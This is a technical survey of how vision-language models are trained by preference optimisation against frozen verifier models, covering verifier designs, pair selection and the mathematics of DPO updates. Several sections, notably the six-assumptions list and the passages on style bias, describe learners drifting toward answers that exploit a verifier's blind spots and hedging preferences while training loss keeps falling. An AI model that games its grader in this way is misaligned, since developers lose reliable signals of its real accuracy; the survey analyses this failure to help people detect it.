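# Self-improvement of vision-language models through preference optimisation with frozen verifiers

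## The training loop and what it assumes

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Given a chart and a question about it, the model writes an answer, usually after some reasoning. Developers have mostly improved such models with data from people, either correct answers to copy or judgements about which of two answers is better. Both are expensive, and few people can supply them for college-level or medical questions. Alternatively, a second model can judge the answers.

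The loop trains a model, the learner, without anyone supplying correct answers. For each prompt (an image plus a question), the learner samples K candidate answers, often four, with some randomness so that they differ. A second model, the frozen verifier, takes in the prompt and the candidates and scores each candidate. Its weights never change during the loop. The best-scored and worst-scored candidates form a preference pair, with the best marked "chosen" and the worst "rejected". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), then adjusts the learner's weights to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO measures this change against a reference model, a fixed copy of the learner.

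*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026), a study from Meta, describes this training loop as common in production systems. In medicine, *LoV3D* (2026) applies the same steps to a model that reads series of brain scans, with four candidates per case. Its verifier is an automated scoring procedure for structured reports, so a verifier need not be a language model.

### One round on an invented example

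Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop sold 40 bicycles in January, 55 in February and 70 in March. The learner is asked how many more it sold in March than in January, and the right answer is 30. The learner writes four candidate answers, and the verifier scores each from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Reasoning | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads 70 and 40, subtracts | 30 | 0.9 |
| B | Misreads the March bar as 65, subtracts 40 | 25 | 0.6 |
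| C | Subtracts February from March | 15 | 0.3 |
| D | Gives the March figure alone | 70 | 0.1 |

A becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one, and the loop discards B and C. The score margin, which is the verifier's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, is 0.8. If the learner was twice as likely to write A as D, one small DPO step might raise that ratio from 2 to 2.1. The step is meant to help with new charts too. It changes weights that the learner uses for every chart, so the learner should become slightly more likely to read both bars and subtract on charts it hasn't seen. The loop then moves on to the next prompt. Any further round starts from the updated learner.

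Suppose the verifier also misreads the March bar as 65. It gives B 0.9 and A 0.6, and the pair becomes B over D. Both answers are wrong, so the update makes a wrong answer more likely. This pair lowers chosen-response precision, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is correct.

A worse case, called a preference reversal, occurs if the verifier scores the wrong answer B highest and the right answer A lowest, perhaps because A is terse. DPO then promotes B and suppresses A. The training program treats all these pairs the same way, since each consists of a prompt and two labelled texts.

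### Why the verifier stays fixed

Freezing the verifier gives the learner a stable target. A score of 0.9 means the same in the third round as in the first. If the verifier changed during training, scores could rise because the learner improved or because the verifier became more lenient, and it would be hard to tell which. Freezing also avoids a second training run and the labelled data it often needs.

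A third, practical reason is that developers can use closed models as verifiers, which they can query but not modify. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Intelligence Growth*, ran a closely related loop with an image generator as the learner and the closed model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With a closed model, developers rely partly on the provider to keep the verifier frozen. Lin also used two closed verifiers and warns that their behaviour may change across versions.

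Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a frozen judge is a bottleneck because it cannot improve while the learner does. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) replaces the separate judge by training one vision-language model to answer questions and to judge its own answers. But a model that misreads a bar in a chart when answering may misread it again when grading. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare verification methods in *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, and list bias and hallucination as the drawbacks of self-evaluation and cost as the drawback of outside verifiers.

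### In what sense this is self-improvement

The verifier is often larger than the learner, so calling the result *self*-improvement needs some justification. In one set of experiments, Lin trained a learner of 2 billion parameters with verifiers of 3 to 8 billion.

One defence of calling this loop self-improvement is that it is automated. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision, and they explicitly allow outside teachers, critics and verifiers. Deng and colleagues prefer a scale with six levels, from L0 (people collect and curate all the data) to L5 (the model generates and curates both images and text). A method is at L2, "peer improvement", if an external model supplies the training data. The loop with a frozen verifier is at L3, "hybrid self-improvement",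 because the model collects its own data but consults an outside verifier.

The two levels differ in who writes the answers. In the loop, the learner writes every text it trains on, and the verifier only judges those texts. A strong verifier may be able to work out that the answer is 30, but this helps the learner only if 30 already appears among the four candidates. Even so, the ranking carries outside knowledge into the learner, so some of the credit for any gain belongs to the verifier, and the term "self-improvement" somewhat overstates the learner's role.

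Training the learner on answers written by a stronger model is usually called distillation. Online reinforcement learning generates and rewards fresh answers at every training step, and its classic form keeps four models in memory (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). DPO can use pairs prepared beforehand.

### Where the loop came from

The loop grew out of work on text-only models. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning for a large set of questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the process. The known answers served as the verifier. They found that the process eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from problems it fails to solve. They addressed this by giving the model the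 correct answers to those problems and having it reason towards them, which also requires an answer key.

A second line of work replaced human judges with models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model compare pairs of responses against a short list of written principles. They used its choices in place of human labels for harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) then reported that AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. AI feedback could beat supervised training alone even when the labelling model was the same checkpoint that training started from.

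DPO appeared in the same year and removed the need for reinforcement learning. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) used it in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* to build nearly the whole loop for text. Their model wrote four responses to each instruction, and a fixed reward model scored them. The best and worst became a pair, and the other two were discarded. They called the repeated version Iterative DPO. Their reward model had learned from human preferences, whereas the loop described here uses a general-purpose model with grading instructions, and the model it trains is a vision-language model.

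Two papers from 2024 used other kinds of judge. Yuan and colleagues kept the four candidates and the best-and-worst pairing but had the learner grade its own answers on a five-point scale, so that its grading could improve along with its answers. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, went back to known answers. They trained a separate verifier on both right and wrong solutions, including the wrong ones that STaR had discarded, and used it to pick the best of many candidates at test time.

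### Benchmarks, and two kinds of prompt

Four sets of questions recur in the evidence.

- MathVista has 6,141 mathematics questions about charts, diagrams and photographs, which Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *MathVista*, drew from 31 datasets. Researchers often use a 1,000-question subset called testmini.
- MMMU has about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, from art to engineering, with a validation set of 900, as Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, describe. Text-only models can answer some of them without the image, according to *MMMU-Pro* (2024), so a gain on MMMU need not mean better vision.
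- BLINK has 14 tasks centred on perception, by the count in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026), such as judging which of several marked points is nearest. People find them easy and models find them hard, as *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) notes.
- ScienceQA has about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions with explanations, from Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Learn to Explain*. Most are at elementary or middle-school level.

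On any benchmark, it matters which questions were used in training. The loop builds its preference pairs from self-training prompts and never uses held-out prompts for sampling, pairing or training. Some papers call accuracy on self-training prompts "transductive".

The distinction between training and held-out questions matters even though the loop never sees a correct answer, because the learner's weights have been adjusted on its own answers to the training questions. The learner may have learned to answer 30 for the bicycle chart without getting any better at charts. Lin therefore held out 200 questions from MMMU, 300 from MathVista and 300 from ScienceQA.

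### Six assumptions

For the loop to produce a better learner, and for its developers to know whether it has, six things need to hold.

1. A correct candidate exists. The verifier can only choose from what the learner wrote, and if all four candidates are wrong, so is the chosen one. The usual measure is pass@K, the share of prompts for which at least one of K candidates is correct. Lin found pass@4 between 0.57 and 0.88 on MMMU, depending mostly on the learner. A pair that contrasts right with wrong needs a wrong candidate as well. If each candidate is independently correct with probability p, the chance of getting at least one of each is 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K. With four candidates that is 88% when p is 0.5, but only 19% when p is 0.05 or 0.95, so very hard and very easy questions teach little. *LoV3D* gets round the hard cases by substituting the reference answer when no candidate scores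 well enough, which brings labels back in.

2. The verifier ranks a correct candidate highest on this task. The last three words matter. A verifier that reads bar charts well may be poor at anatomy diagrams, and a check on the charts will not reveal it.

3. The verifier's errors do not push in a common direction. Every verifier makes mistakes. If they are unrelated, some will favour longer answers and others shorter ones, and over many pairs much of the effect should cancel. A verifier that regularly favours long, confident explanations errs the same way each time, and the updates add up.

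4. What the learner learns carries over to new prompts. Even perfectly labelled pairs could teach habits that help only on the questions they came from. A better verifier would not fix that.

5. The verifier stays reliable as the learner changes. A check made before training covers the mistakes of the untrained learner. Later the learner writes different answers, and training has worked hardest against the mistakes that the verifier penalised. Those it accepts can survive or spread. The blind-spot rate, the share of the learner's wrong answers that the verifier accepts, may therefore rise although the verifier itself has not changed at all.

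6. Harm would show in the figures that developers watch during training. The most common such figure is the training loss, which reflects how well the learner separates chosen answers from rejected ones. It can fall whether or not the chosen answers are correct, and in Lin's MMMU runs it went on falling while the learner got worse. The average verifier score has a similar weakness, since it repeats whatever mistakes the verifier makes. Accuracy on the self-training prompts looks like a sounder check, but it requires an answer key, and on ScienceQA Lin saw it rise while held-out accuracy fell.

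## How published systems score answers and form pairs

How the verifier scores answers and how the loop turns those scores into pairs determine what the learner learns from. Papers from 2024 to 2026 make these two design choices in quite different ways. Their verifiers fall into six kinds.

| Kind of verifier | What it works from, besides the image and the answer | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
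| General model with a fixed rubric | The question and one set of grading instructions | One score |
| General model with a checklist | Criteria written for this particular prompt | A score per criterion, then a total or a verdict |
| Program | Outside measurements and rules of consistency | Points for each field of a structured answer |
| Trained reward model | The question, plus habits learned from past comparisons | One number |
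| Image-text similarity | Nothing else, not even the question | The closeness of text and image |
| Internal features | The activations of a frozen vision-language model | The share of the answer's concepts that the image also activates |

### A general model with a rubric

The most direct way to score an answer is to ask a capable vision-language model. In the June 2026 version of the recipe, Lin gave the verifier a rubric of up to six yes-or-no sub-questions. For the bicycle chart, these might cover whether the answer reads the January bar correctly, reads the March bar correctly, and subtracts correctly. The verifier has no answer key. It replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and the training program extracts a score between 0 and 1. In the September 2026 version, two closed Google models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored the answers.

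Sub-questions make a score easier to inspect, but a verifier that misreads the March bar will still give candidate A a lower score, however carefully the rubric is worded.

Prompted judges also respond to style. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, reworded 96 answers from an untuned model without changing their claims. They replaced "there is" with "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three judges (Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) all scored the reworded answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 on averages between 2.1 and 2.4, but each flagged only one to three fewer answers as hallucinated.

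A shift of that size would rarely reverse the order of a clearly right answer and a clearly wrong one. It matters when candidates are close in quality, and because it is always in the same direction, it can add up over thousands of pairs. In VLFeedback, an existing collection of answers rated by language models, Liang and colleagues found 1.48 times as many hedging phrases in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones.

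### Criteria written for each prompt

A fixed rubric asks the same things of every answer. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, write a separate checklist for each question instead. Several strong models draft the list independently, and a further prompt merges the drafts, so that one model's misperception is less likely to survive. Each item has a criterion, a reference answer and a weight from 1 (helpful) to 3 (key). Items are either essential, meaning that a sound answer has to satisfy them, or additional. A judge with 30 billion parameters then gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1. It grades every answer three times, and the median for each item counts. The total is the weighted sum

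r = Σ w_k s_k,

where w_k is the weight of item k and s_k its score.

For the bicycle chart, a checklist might have one essential item, "the difference is 30", with weight 3, and two additional items, "March is 70" and "January is 40", with weight 2 each. Candidate A gets all 7 points. B has the wrong value for March and gets 2 points for January. C and D each get 2 points for March.

With reference values, the judge can compare the text of an answer with the number 70 and rely less on its own reading of the bar. The models that draft the checklist then have to read the bar correctly, and if they write down 65, three rounds of grading won't catch the error. Yu and colleagues therefore give these models human annotations where a dataset has trustworthy ones. That should improve the checklists, but it means the method uses labels. Grading also covers only the listed items, so an answer that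 satisfies them all but adds an invented detail can still get full marks.

SuperIntelliAgent, the image-generation system of Lin and colleagues, takes its conditions from the prompt itself. The description "three black keys, four chickens and a fabric blanket" becomes seven questions, such as whether there are keys, whether there are three of them and whether they are black. The verifier scores each condition from 0 to 1, and it accepts an image only if the lowest score reaches a threshold τ:

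min_i s_i ≥ τ.

Under this rule, satisfying the other six conditions cannot make up for a missing chicken, as it might under an average. However, the verifier's instructions, printed in the same paper's appendix, tell it to average the scores and pass an image if the average exceeds 0.95. An image with six conditions at 1 and one at 0.7 averages 0.957 and passes. The experiments use a third rule, in which GPT-4o-mini gives each image a single score from 0 to 100, so the reported results are weak evidence about the lowest-score rule. The conditions also come from the prompt, so none of them covers a deformed hand or a stray object that the prompt never mentioned.

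### Checks by a program

A program can grade answers that have a fixed form. The learner in *LoV3D* writes its report on a brain scan as labelled fields: a severity level for each of several brain regions, the direction of change since the last scan, a diagnosis, and some free text. A separate program, FreeSurfer, measures the volume of each region, and the learner never sees these measurements for the current scan. The verifier converts each volume to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the norm for the patient's age and sex. For regions that shrink in Alzheimer's disease, a z-score above −0.5 counts as normal, one at or below −1.5 as severe, and anything between as mild. The verifier can then check the learner's severity labels against these categories.

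Sharp thresholds also create noise. Scores of −0.48 and −0.52 describe nearly identical brains, but one is labelled normal and the other mild. When a score is within 0.25 of a threshold, the verifier therefore gives partial credit for the neighbouring label, and the amount depends on the learner's stated confidence.

The verifier also checks whether the report is consistent. If the learner labels a region abnormal, the reasoning text must mention that region. Because neurodegeneration doesn't reverse, a label two or more levels milder than the previous one counts as implausible. For follow-up scans, anatomy and diagnosis each make up 25% of the score, change over time 20%, and the reasoning and the summary 15% each. When the developers rebuilt the pairs with four other sets of weights, 91–97% of the pairs stayed the same, so the seemingly arbitrary choice of weights matters little. A multiplier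 is supposed to discount the whole report after a wrong diagnosis, but the formula as printed multiplies by 2.0 for the worst errors, which would raise a positive score.

This kind of grading gives the same result every time, but its measurements and its check on the free text both have weaknesses. FreeSurfer is less reliable in shrunken tissue, where the border between grey and white matter is hard to find. The check on the reasoning looks for mentions of the right regions, so a paragraph could pass even if what it says about the hippocampus is wrong. The correct diagnoses come from clinical assessments, so the system still needs human labels, though it doesn't need human preferences between reports.

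### Scores without instructions

The remaining verifiers follow no written criteria. A trained reward model learns from many comparisons between answers, then gives each new answer a single score. Yu and colleagues list MM-RLHF-Reward, IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward among the models built for images and text. They object that such models are not transparent and that their scores are too coarse to guide subtle visual reasoning. In their tests, a general model with checklists matched known preferences 75% of the time, compared with 69% for Skywork-VL Reward. A reward model can also learn to favour whatever its training comparisons favoured, including long or neatly formatted answers.

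Image-text similarity is cheaper. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, score each sentence s of an answer as

R(s) = λR_I(s) + (1 − λ)R_T(s).

R_T is the probability that the learner assigns to the sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). R_I measures how well the sentence fits the image according to CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. R_I equals 100 times the cosine between the image and sentence vectors, or zero if the cosine is negative. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two scores. The method is partly self-rewarding because, although CLIP is frozen, R_T changes whenever training updates the learner.

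Zhou and colleagues added R_I because a learner can assign a sentence high probability from the text alone, whatever the picture shows. But the two terms have very different scales. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has an R_T of 0.12, while a cosine of 0.30 gives an R_I of 30. If the formula is applied as written, the CLIP score determines almost every comparison unless λ is tiny.

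CLIP is better at scoring captions than reasoning. It can reward a sentence for naming things in the picture, but it would probably give "30 more bicycles" and "25 more bicycles" about the same score for the same chart. It also accepts at most 77 tokens of text at a time.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call their method "judge-free" because no large model grades the answers. In the terms used here it still has a frozen verifier, namely CLIP. The learner writes two captions for each image, with different amounts of deliberate hallucination. At every step it has one probability distribution over the next token when it uses the image, t_c, and another when it ignores the image, t_u. The method mixes them:

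t = (1 − h)t_c + h t_u.

The mixing creates the contrast between the two captions, and a higher h means more guessing. The caption with the lower h is initially labelled as chosen. CLIP then scores each caption sentence by sentence, and the labels are swapped if the rejected caption has the higher average, so the final chosen caption never has a lower average than the rejected one.

The newest approach, by Liang and colleagues, uses the internal activations of a vision-language model. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses those activations as a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Their version sorts the features into three groups: those for images only, those for text only and those that both can activate. If S_T is the set of shared features that the answer activates and S_V the set that the image activates, the grounding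 score is

|S_V ∩ S_T| / |S_T|.

An answer that activates 40 shared features, 30 of which the image also activates, scores 0.75. Hedging tends to activate text-only features, so it should earn nothing. But the score counts concepts, and "the zebra is left of the giraffe" may activate much the same concepts as "the giraffe is left of the zebra". In the main experiments, the candidates also came from a pool of 12 other models. A separate experiment tested the score on a learner's own answers.

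### From scores to pairs

Lin and *LoV3D* each sample four answers and pair the best-scored with the worst-scored. Zhou and colleagues also use scores while the answers are being generated. The learner proposes several versions of each sentence, and only the best-scored and worst-scored versions are continued to the next sentence. The finished answers with the highest and lowest total scores form the pair.

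Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored candidates gives a large contrast, but it also selects for the verifier's largest errors. Suppose four candidates are equally good and the verifier's scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 0.21 on average, from noise alone.

A minimum margin removes some of these pairs. Lin's June version requires a difference of at least 0.25, while Lin and colleagues used 0.15 on a similar scale in their experiments. In the example just given, about 29% of prompts would still meet the 0.25 margin by chance, but fewer than 1% would if the standard deviation were 0.05. The margin should therefore depend on how noisy the verifier is on the task, and one that works for charts may be too low for anatomy.

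A margin also says nothing about whether the chosen answer is any good, because scores of 0.4 and 0.1 pass as easily as 0.9 and 0.6. (Later experiments filter by the score of the chosen answer instead.) The rules of Yu and colleagues cover both points:

- The chosen answer must get full credit on the essential items, with at most one partial credit. Answers that fall into repetition or mix languages are out.
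- The rejected answer must fail at least one essential item or get only partial credit on at least two.
- The totals must differ by at least 5 points.
- Each prompt contributes at most four pairs, those with the largest differences.
- No answer may appear in more than two pairs.

On the invented checklist above, A beats B, C and D by exactly 5 points each. All three pairs qualify, but A may appear in only two, so one must be dropped. Because the totals are plain sums, the margin also prevents any question whose weights add up to less than 5 from producing a pair, however clearly the answers differ.

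A system also needs a rule for ties. If all four candidates score 0.9, requiring any positive margin removes the prompt. If two tie for first and a third scores far lower, the pair passes, but the choice between the top two is arbitrary. Ties are common when scores are coarse. If a score were the share of six sub-questions answered "yes", it could take only seven values, and a margin of 0.25 would require a difference of at least two sub-questions.

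A scoring formula can favour longer answers. Zhou and colleagues add up the scores of an answer's sentences, and no sentence can score below zero. If we ignore the small R_T term and set λ to 1, three accurate sentences scoring 30 each total 90, while five vaguer ones scoring 22 each total 110, so the longer answer ranks higher. Deng, Zhao and colleagues take the average instead, which removes this advantage. To control length, Yu and colleagues tell the learner, in one of their two setups, to write concise candidate answers.

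SuperIntelliAgent forms pairs from successive attempts at the same prompt. The learner makes an image, and if the image fails, the verifier writes a critique and the learner tries again, up to five times. Once an attempt passes, the system pairs it with each earlier failure, which becomes the rejected image. If nothing passes, the system discards the prompt. The learner makes the chosen image using the critique, but the pair keeps only the original prompt, so training pushes the learner to produce such images without a critique.

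When the best candidate is poor, *LoV3D* uses the reference report as the chosen answer and keeps the worst candidate as the rejected one. The chosen answer is therefore correct, but the model being trained didn't generate it. On those prompts, the method is close to ordinary training on labelled examples. The two reports may also differ in phrasing as well as accuracy.

### How often a prompt gives a usable pair

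If the learner has probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance that K independent candidates include both a right and a wrong answer is q = 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K, which depends heavily on both p and K.

| p | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

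Sampling more candidates helps with very easy and very hard prompts, and Yu and colleagues draw 32 for each prompt. This takes eight times as much computation as drawing four, and each extra candidate is another chance for a wrongly scored answer to rank first. To limit the number of very easy and very hard prompts, they also have four models answer each question beforehand and keep only the questions on which the models disagree. That should remove many prompts with p near 0 or 1, although disagreement between models isn't the same as disagreement among one learner's own answers.

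The number of usable pairs also depends on how the learner's accuracy varies across questions. With K = 4, a learner with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly gets usable pairs from 87.5% of them. A learner with a 95% chance on half the questions and a 5% chance on the rest has the same average accuracy but gets usable pairs from only 19%.

Real learners seem to lie between the two. The smallest learner in Lin's September experiments got 49.5% of MMMU questions right before training. If every question had been close to a coin toss for it, at least one of four candidates would have been right about 93% of the time, but Lin measured 58%. Part of the gap may arise because the measurement seems to cover only prompts that had already produced pairs, which would exclude many questions the learner always gets right. But the gap also suggests that a learner's answers to the same question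 tend to be right or wrong together.

A prompt can stay in the training data even when all four candidates are wrong, because their scores will usually still differ and the highest and lowest can form a pair. With that same learner and Gemini-3.1-Pro as verifier, 41% of the pairs had a correct chosen answer, 12% were preference reversals, and the remaining 47% had a wrong answer on both sides.

SuperIntelliAgent is stricter and discards far more. On DPG-Bench, a benchmark of 1,065 detailed image descriptions, the system skipped 1,033 prompts with its smaller learner because either the first image passed or every attempt failed, leaving 32 (3%). With at most five failures each, those 32 prompts could supply no more than 160 pairs, but Lin and colleagues report 241, so the pairing in the experiments was probably looser than the published algorithm.

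### Pairs made by damaging the input

Some methods deliberately create a gap in quality between the two answers in a pair. Tan, Cao and colleagues do this in *Beyond Human Data* because they found that randomly sampled answers are often too similar in quality to make good pairs. Their learner answers each question twice, once with the original image and once with a heavily noised copy, and the answer to the noisy copy becomes the rejected one. To widen the gap, the learner also describes the original image and uses the description to improve the chosen answer. During training, both answers are paired with the original image, so the learner becomes less likely to give the noisy copy's answer when the image is clear.

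Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, have the learner write both descriptions in each pair. It writes the chosen one from a prompt that leads it through the image step by step. It writes the rejected one either from an image with distorted colours or low resolution, or from a prompt that invites it to describe imaginary objects. In one example, the image's colours had shifted, so the learner wrote in the rejected description that a skier's blue and yellow jacket was purple.

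These methods need no ranking and therefore no verifier, and every image can yield a pair. However, they guarantee only that the two answers arose under different conditions, not that the chosen answer is right or that the rejected one is wrong. If the learner misreads the March bar on a sharp chart as it does on a blurred one, it will answer 25 both times. In another example from the same paper, the description of the low-resolution image gets the blue and yellow clothing right, but training still suppresses that description.

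The two answers also differ in ways unrelated to accuracy. A chosen answer from a detailed, step-by-step prompt is likely to be longer and more orderly than a rejected one, and the learner can learn those differences alone. Yu and colleagues add that damaged inputs produce mistakes unlike those the learner makes in normal use, so the pairs may correct errors it rarely makes.

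## What the preference update does, mathematically

DPO turns each preference pair into a small change in the learner's weights. The formula for that change shows how much a correct pair helps, how much damage a wrong one can do, and why the training loss can fall while the learner gets worse. (All logarithms here are natural.)

### From a reward to a loss

The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from a goal that doesn't mention pairs. Suppose that every answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number that is higher for better answers. A model π gives each answer a probability π(y|x). The goal is a model whose answers earn a high average reward but which stays close to the reference model π_ref:

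maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E is the average over the answers that π writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π_ref. Without the penalty, the model could produce strange texts on which the reward is unreliable, or write one high-reward answer every time.

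This problem has an exact solution. Define

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π∗).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π∗. So π∗ maximises the objective.

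The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by e^{r/β} and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model answers the bicycle question correctly 40% of the time, and a right answer has reward 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 1, the best model is right 64% of the time. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for a right answer is about 22,000, and the best model is almost always right. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the best model, whatever its reward.

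Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible text. But the definition of π∗ can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

DPO then brings in a standard model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}).

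Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the two β log Z(x) terms cancel, and what remains contains only probabilities that a computer can work out. The last step is to put the learner π in place of π∗ and look for the weights under which the recorded preferences are most probable. That means minimising the loss

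−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)).

Δ measures how far the learner has shifted towards the chosen answer, relative to the rejected one, since training began. In the earlier example, one step raised the ratio between A and D from 2 to 2.1, so Δ is log(2.1/2), or about 0.05. Δ depends only on the proportional change in the ratio, not on its starting value.

*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best model. So if a verifier scores all four answers about a difficult chart too high by the same amount, that error alone does no harm.

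Other parts fit less well. The loss contains the labels but not the scores, so a pair with a score margin of 0.8 counts no more than one with a margin of 0.05. Bradley-Terry also assumes that preferences are noisy, so the weaker answer is sometimes preferred. The loop records only one outcome per pair, so the loss keeps falling as Δ grows and never reaches a minimum. In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps determine where training stops. Finally, the update trains the learner towards whatever reward would explain the verifier's choices, and this reward tracks correctness only as far as those choices do.

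### What one pair does to the weights

Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one pair, that direction is

βσ(−βΔ) × [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

The bracketed term is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front scales it, and shrinks as the learner gets better at separating the two answers.

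At the start, the learner equals the reference model, so for every pair Δ is 0, the loss is log 2, or 0.693, and σ(−βΔ) is 0.5. With β = 0.1, the value Lin used, the loss is 0.313 and σ(−βΔ) is 0.27 once Δ reaches 10. A Δ of 10 means that the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has changed by a factor of 22,000, but if each answer has 50 tokens, this takes a change of only about 10% in the probability of each token.

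The weight matters a great deal in practice. *Direct Preference Optimization* tests a simpler method that raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. Asked to summarise forum posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If two answers open with the same words, the terms for those words are identical and cancel in the bracket, so the training signal starts at the first token where the answers differ.

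Longer texts also contribute more terms to the gradient. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) applied DPO to Janus-Pro, which both answers questions about images and generates them. An image took 576 tokens and a text answer 30 to 100, and the gradients from image pairs were 11 to 14 times as large as those from text pairs. The differences among text answers are smaller, but a verifier's mistakes on long answers will tend to move the weights further than mistakes on short ones.

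In the same experiments, when Rao and Rachuri trained on image pairs alone, the loss finished at 0.691, almost exactly where it began, and the images got no better. The learner had found nothing that separated chosen images from rejected ones. A loss that stays near 0.693 therefore suggests that the learner has gained nothing from the pairs. Even if the loss falls, that shows only that the learner has picked up some regularity in the labels.

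According to a one-step theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises an answer's probability if the answer wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies. At the start, the implied win rate is 50% for every comparison. In the loop, the verifier determines which answer wins, so a wrong answer that it regularly ranks first will become more probable.

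### Reversals, and pairs of two wrong answers

Swapping the labels of a pair changes the sign of the bracket. At the start of training, Δ is zero for either order, so the weight is the same and the update from the swapped pair is the exact negative of the correct update, as Lin proves in the September 2026 paper.

After training starts, the correct and reversed orders no longer have equal weight. Suppose the learner has come to favour A over D, so that Δ is 10 for the correct order and −10 for the reversed order. The reversed order then has a σ-weight of 0.73, and the correct order has 0.27. In general, the ratio of the reversed order's weight to the correct order's is e^{βΔ}, where Δ is the value for the correct order, because σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t.

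| Δ for the correct order | Loss, correct pair | σ-weight, correct pair | σ-weight, reversed pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20.1 |

The comparison is between two labellings of one pair, but the loop normally uses only one. If the verifier wrongly ranks D above A, the learner can come to favour A only by learning from other charts. The more it does, the more strongly the mislabelled pair pushes against that correct preference. Otherwise, training fits the wrong label, and the pair's weight declines like that of any other pair. Reversed labels therefore do the most harm when the rest of the data is good.

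How many reversals would it take to ruin an update? Lin works out an idealised case. Suppose that every correct pair contributes the same vector g∗, and that each pair is independently reversed with probability ρ. The expected update is

(1 − ρ)g∗ − ρg∗ = (1 − 2ρ)g∗.

At a noise rate of ρ = 0.1, the update keeps 80% of its length, and at ρ = 0.5 it is zero. Below 0.5, this kind of noise shortens the update without changing its direction, so it makes learning slower but not harmful.

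Lin's measurements don't fit this model. With the smallest learner and Gemini-3.1-Pro, 12% of the MMMU pairs were reversed, which should leave 76% of the signal. With an 8-billion-parameter learner and Gemini-2.5-Pro, 15.1% were reversed, which should leave 70%. Yet in the second case the update had a cosine of −0.13 with the direction that would have improved held-out performance, while correctly labelled pairs would have given +0.31. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.)

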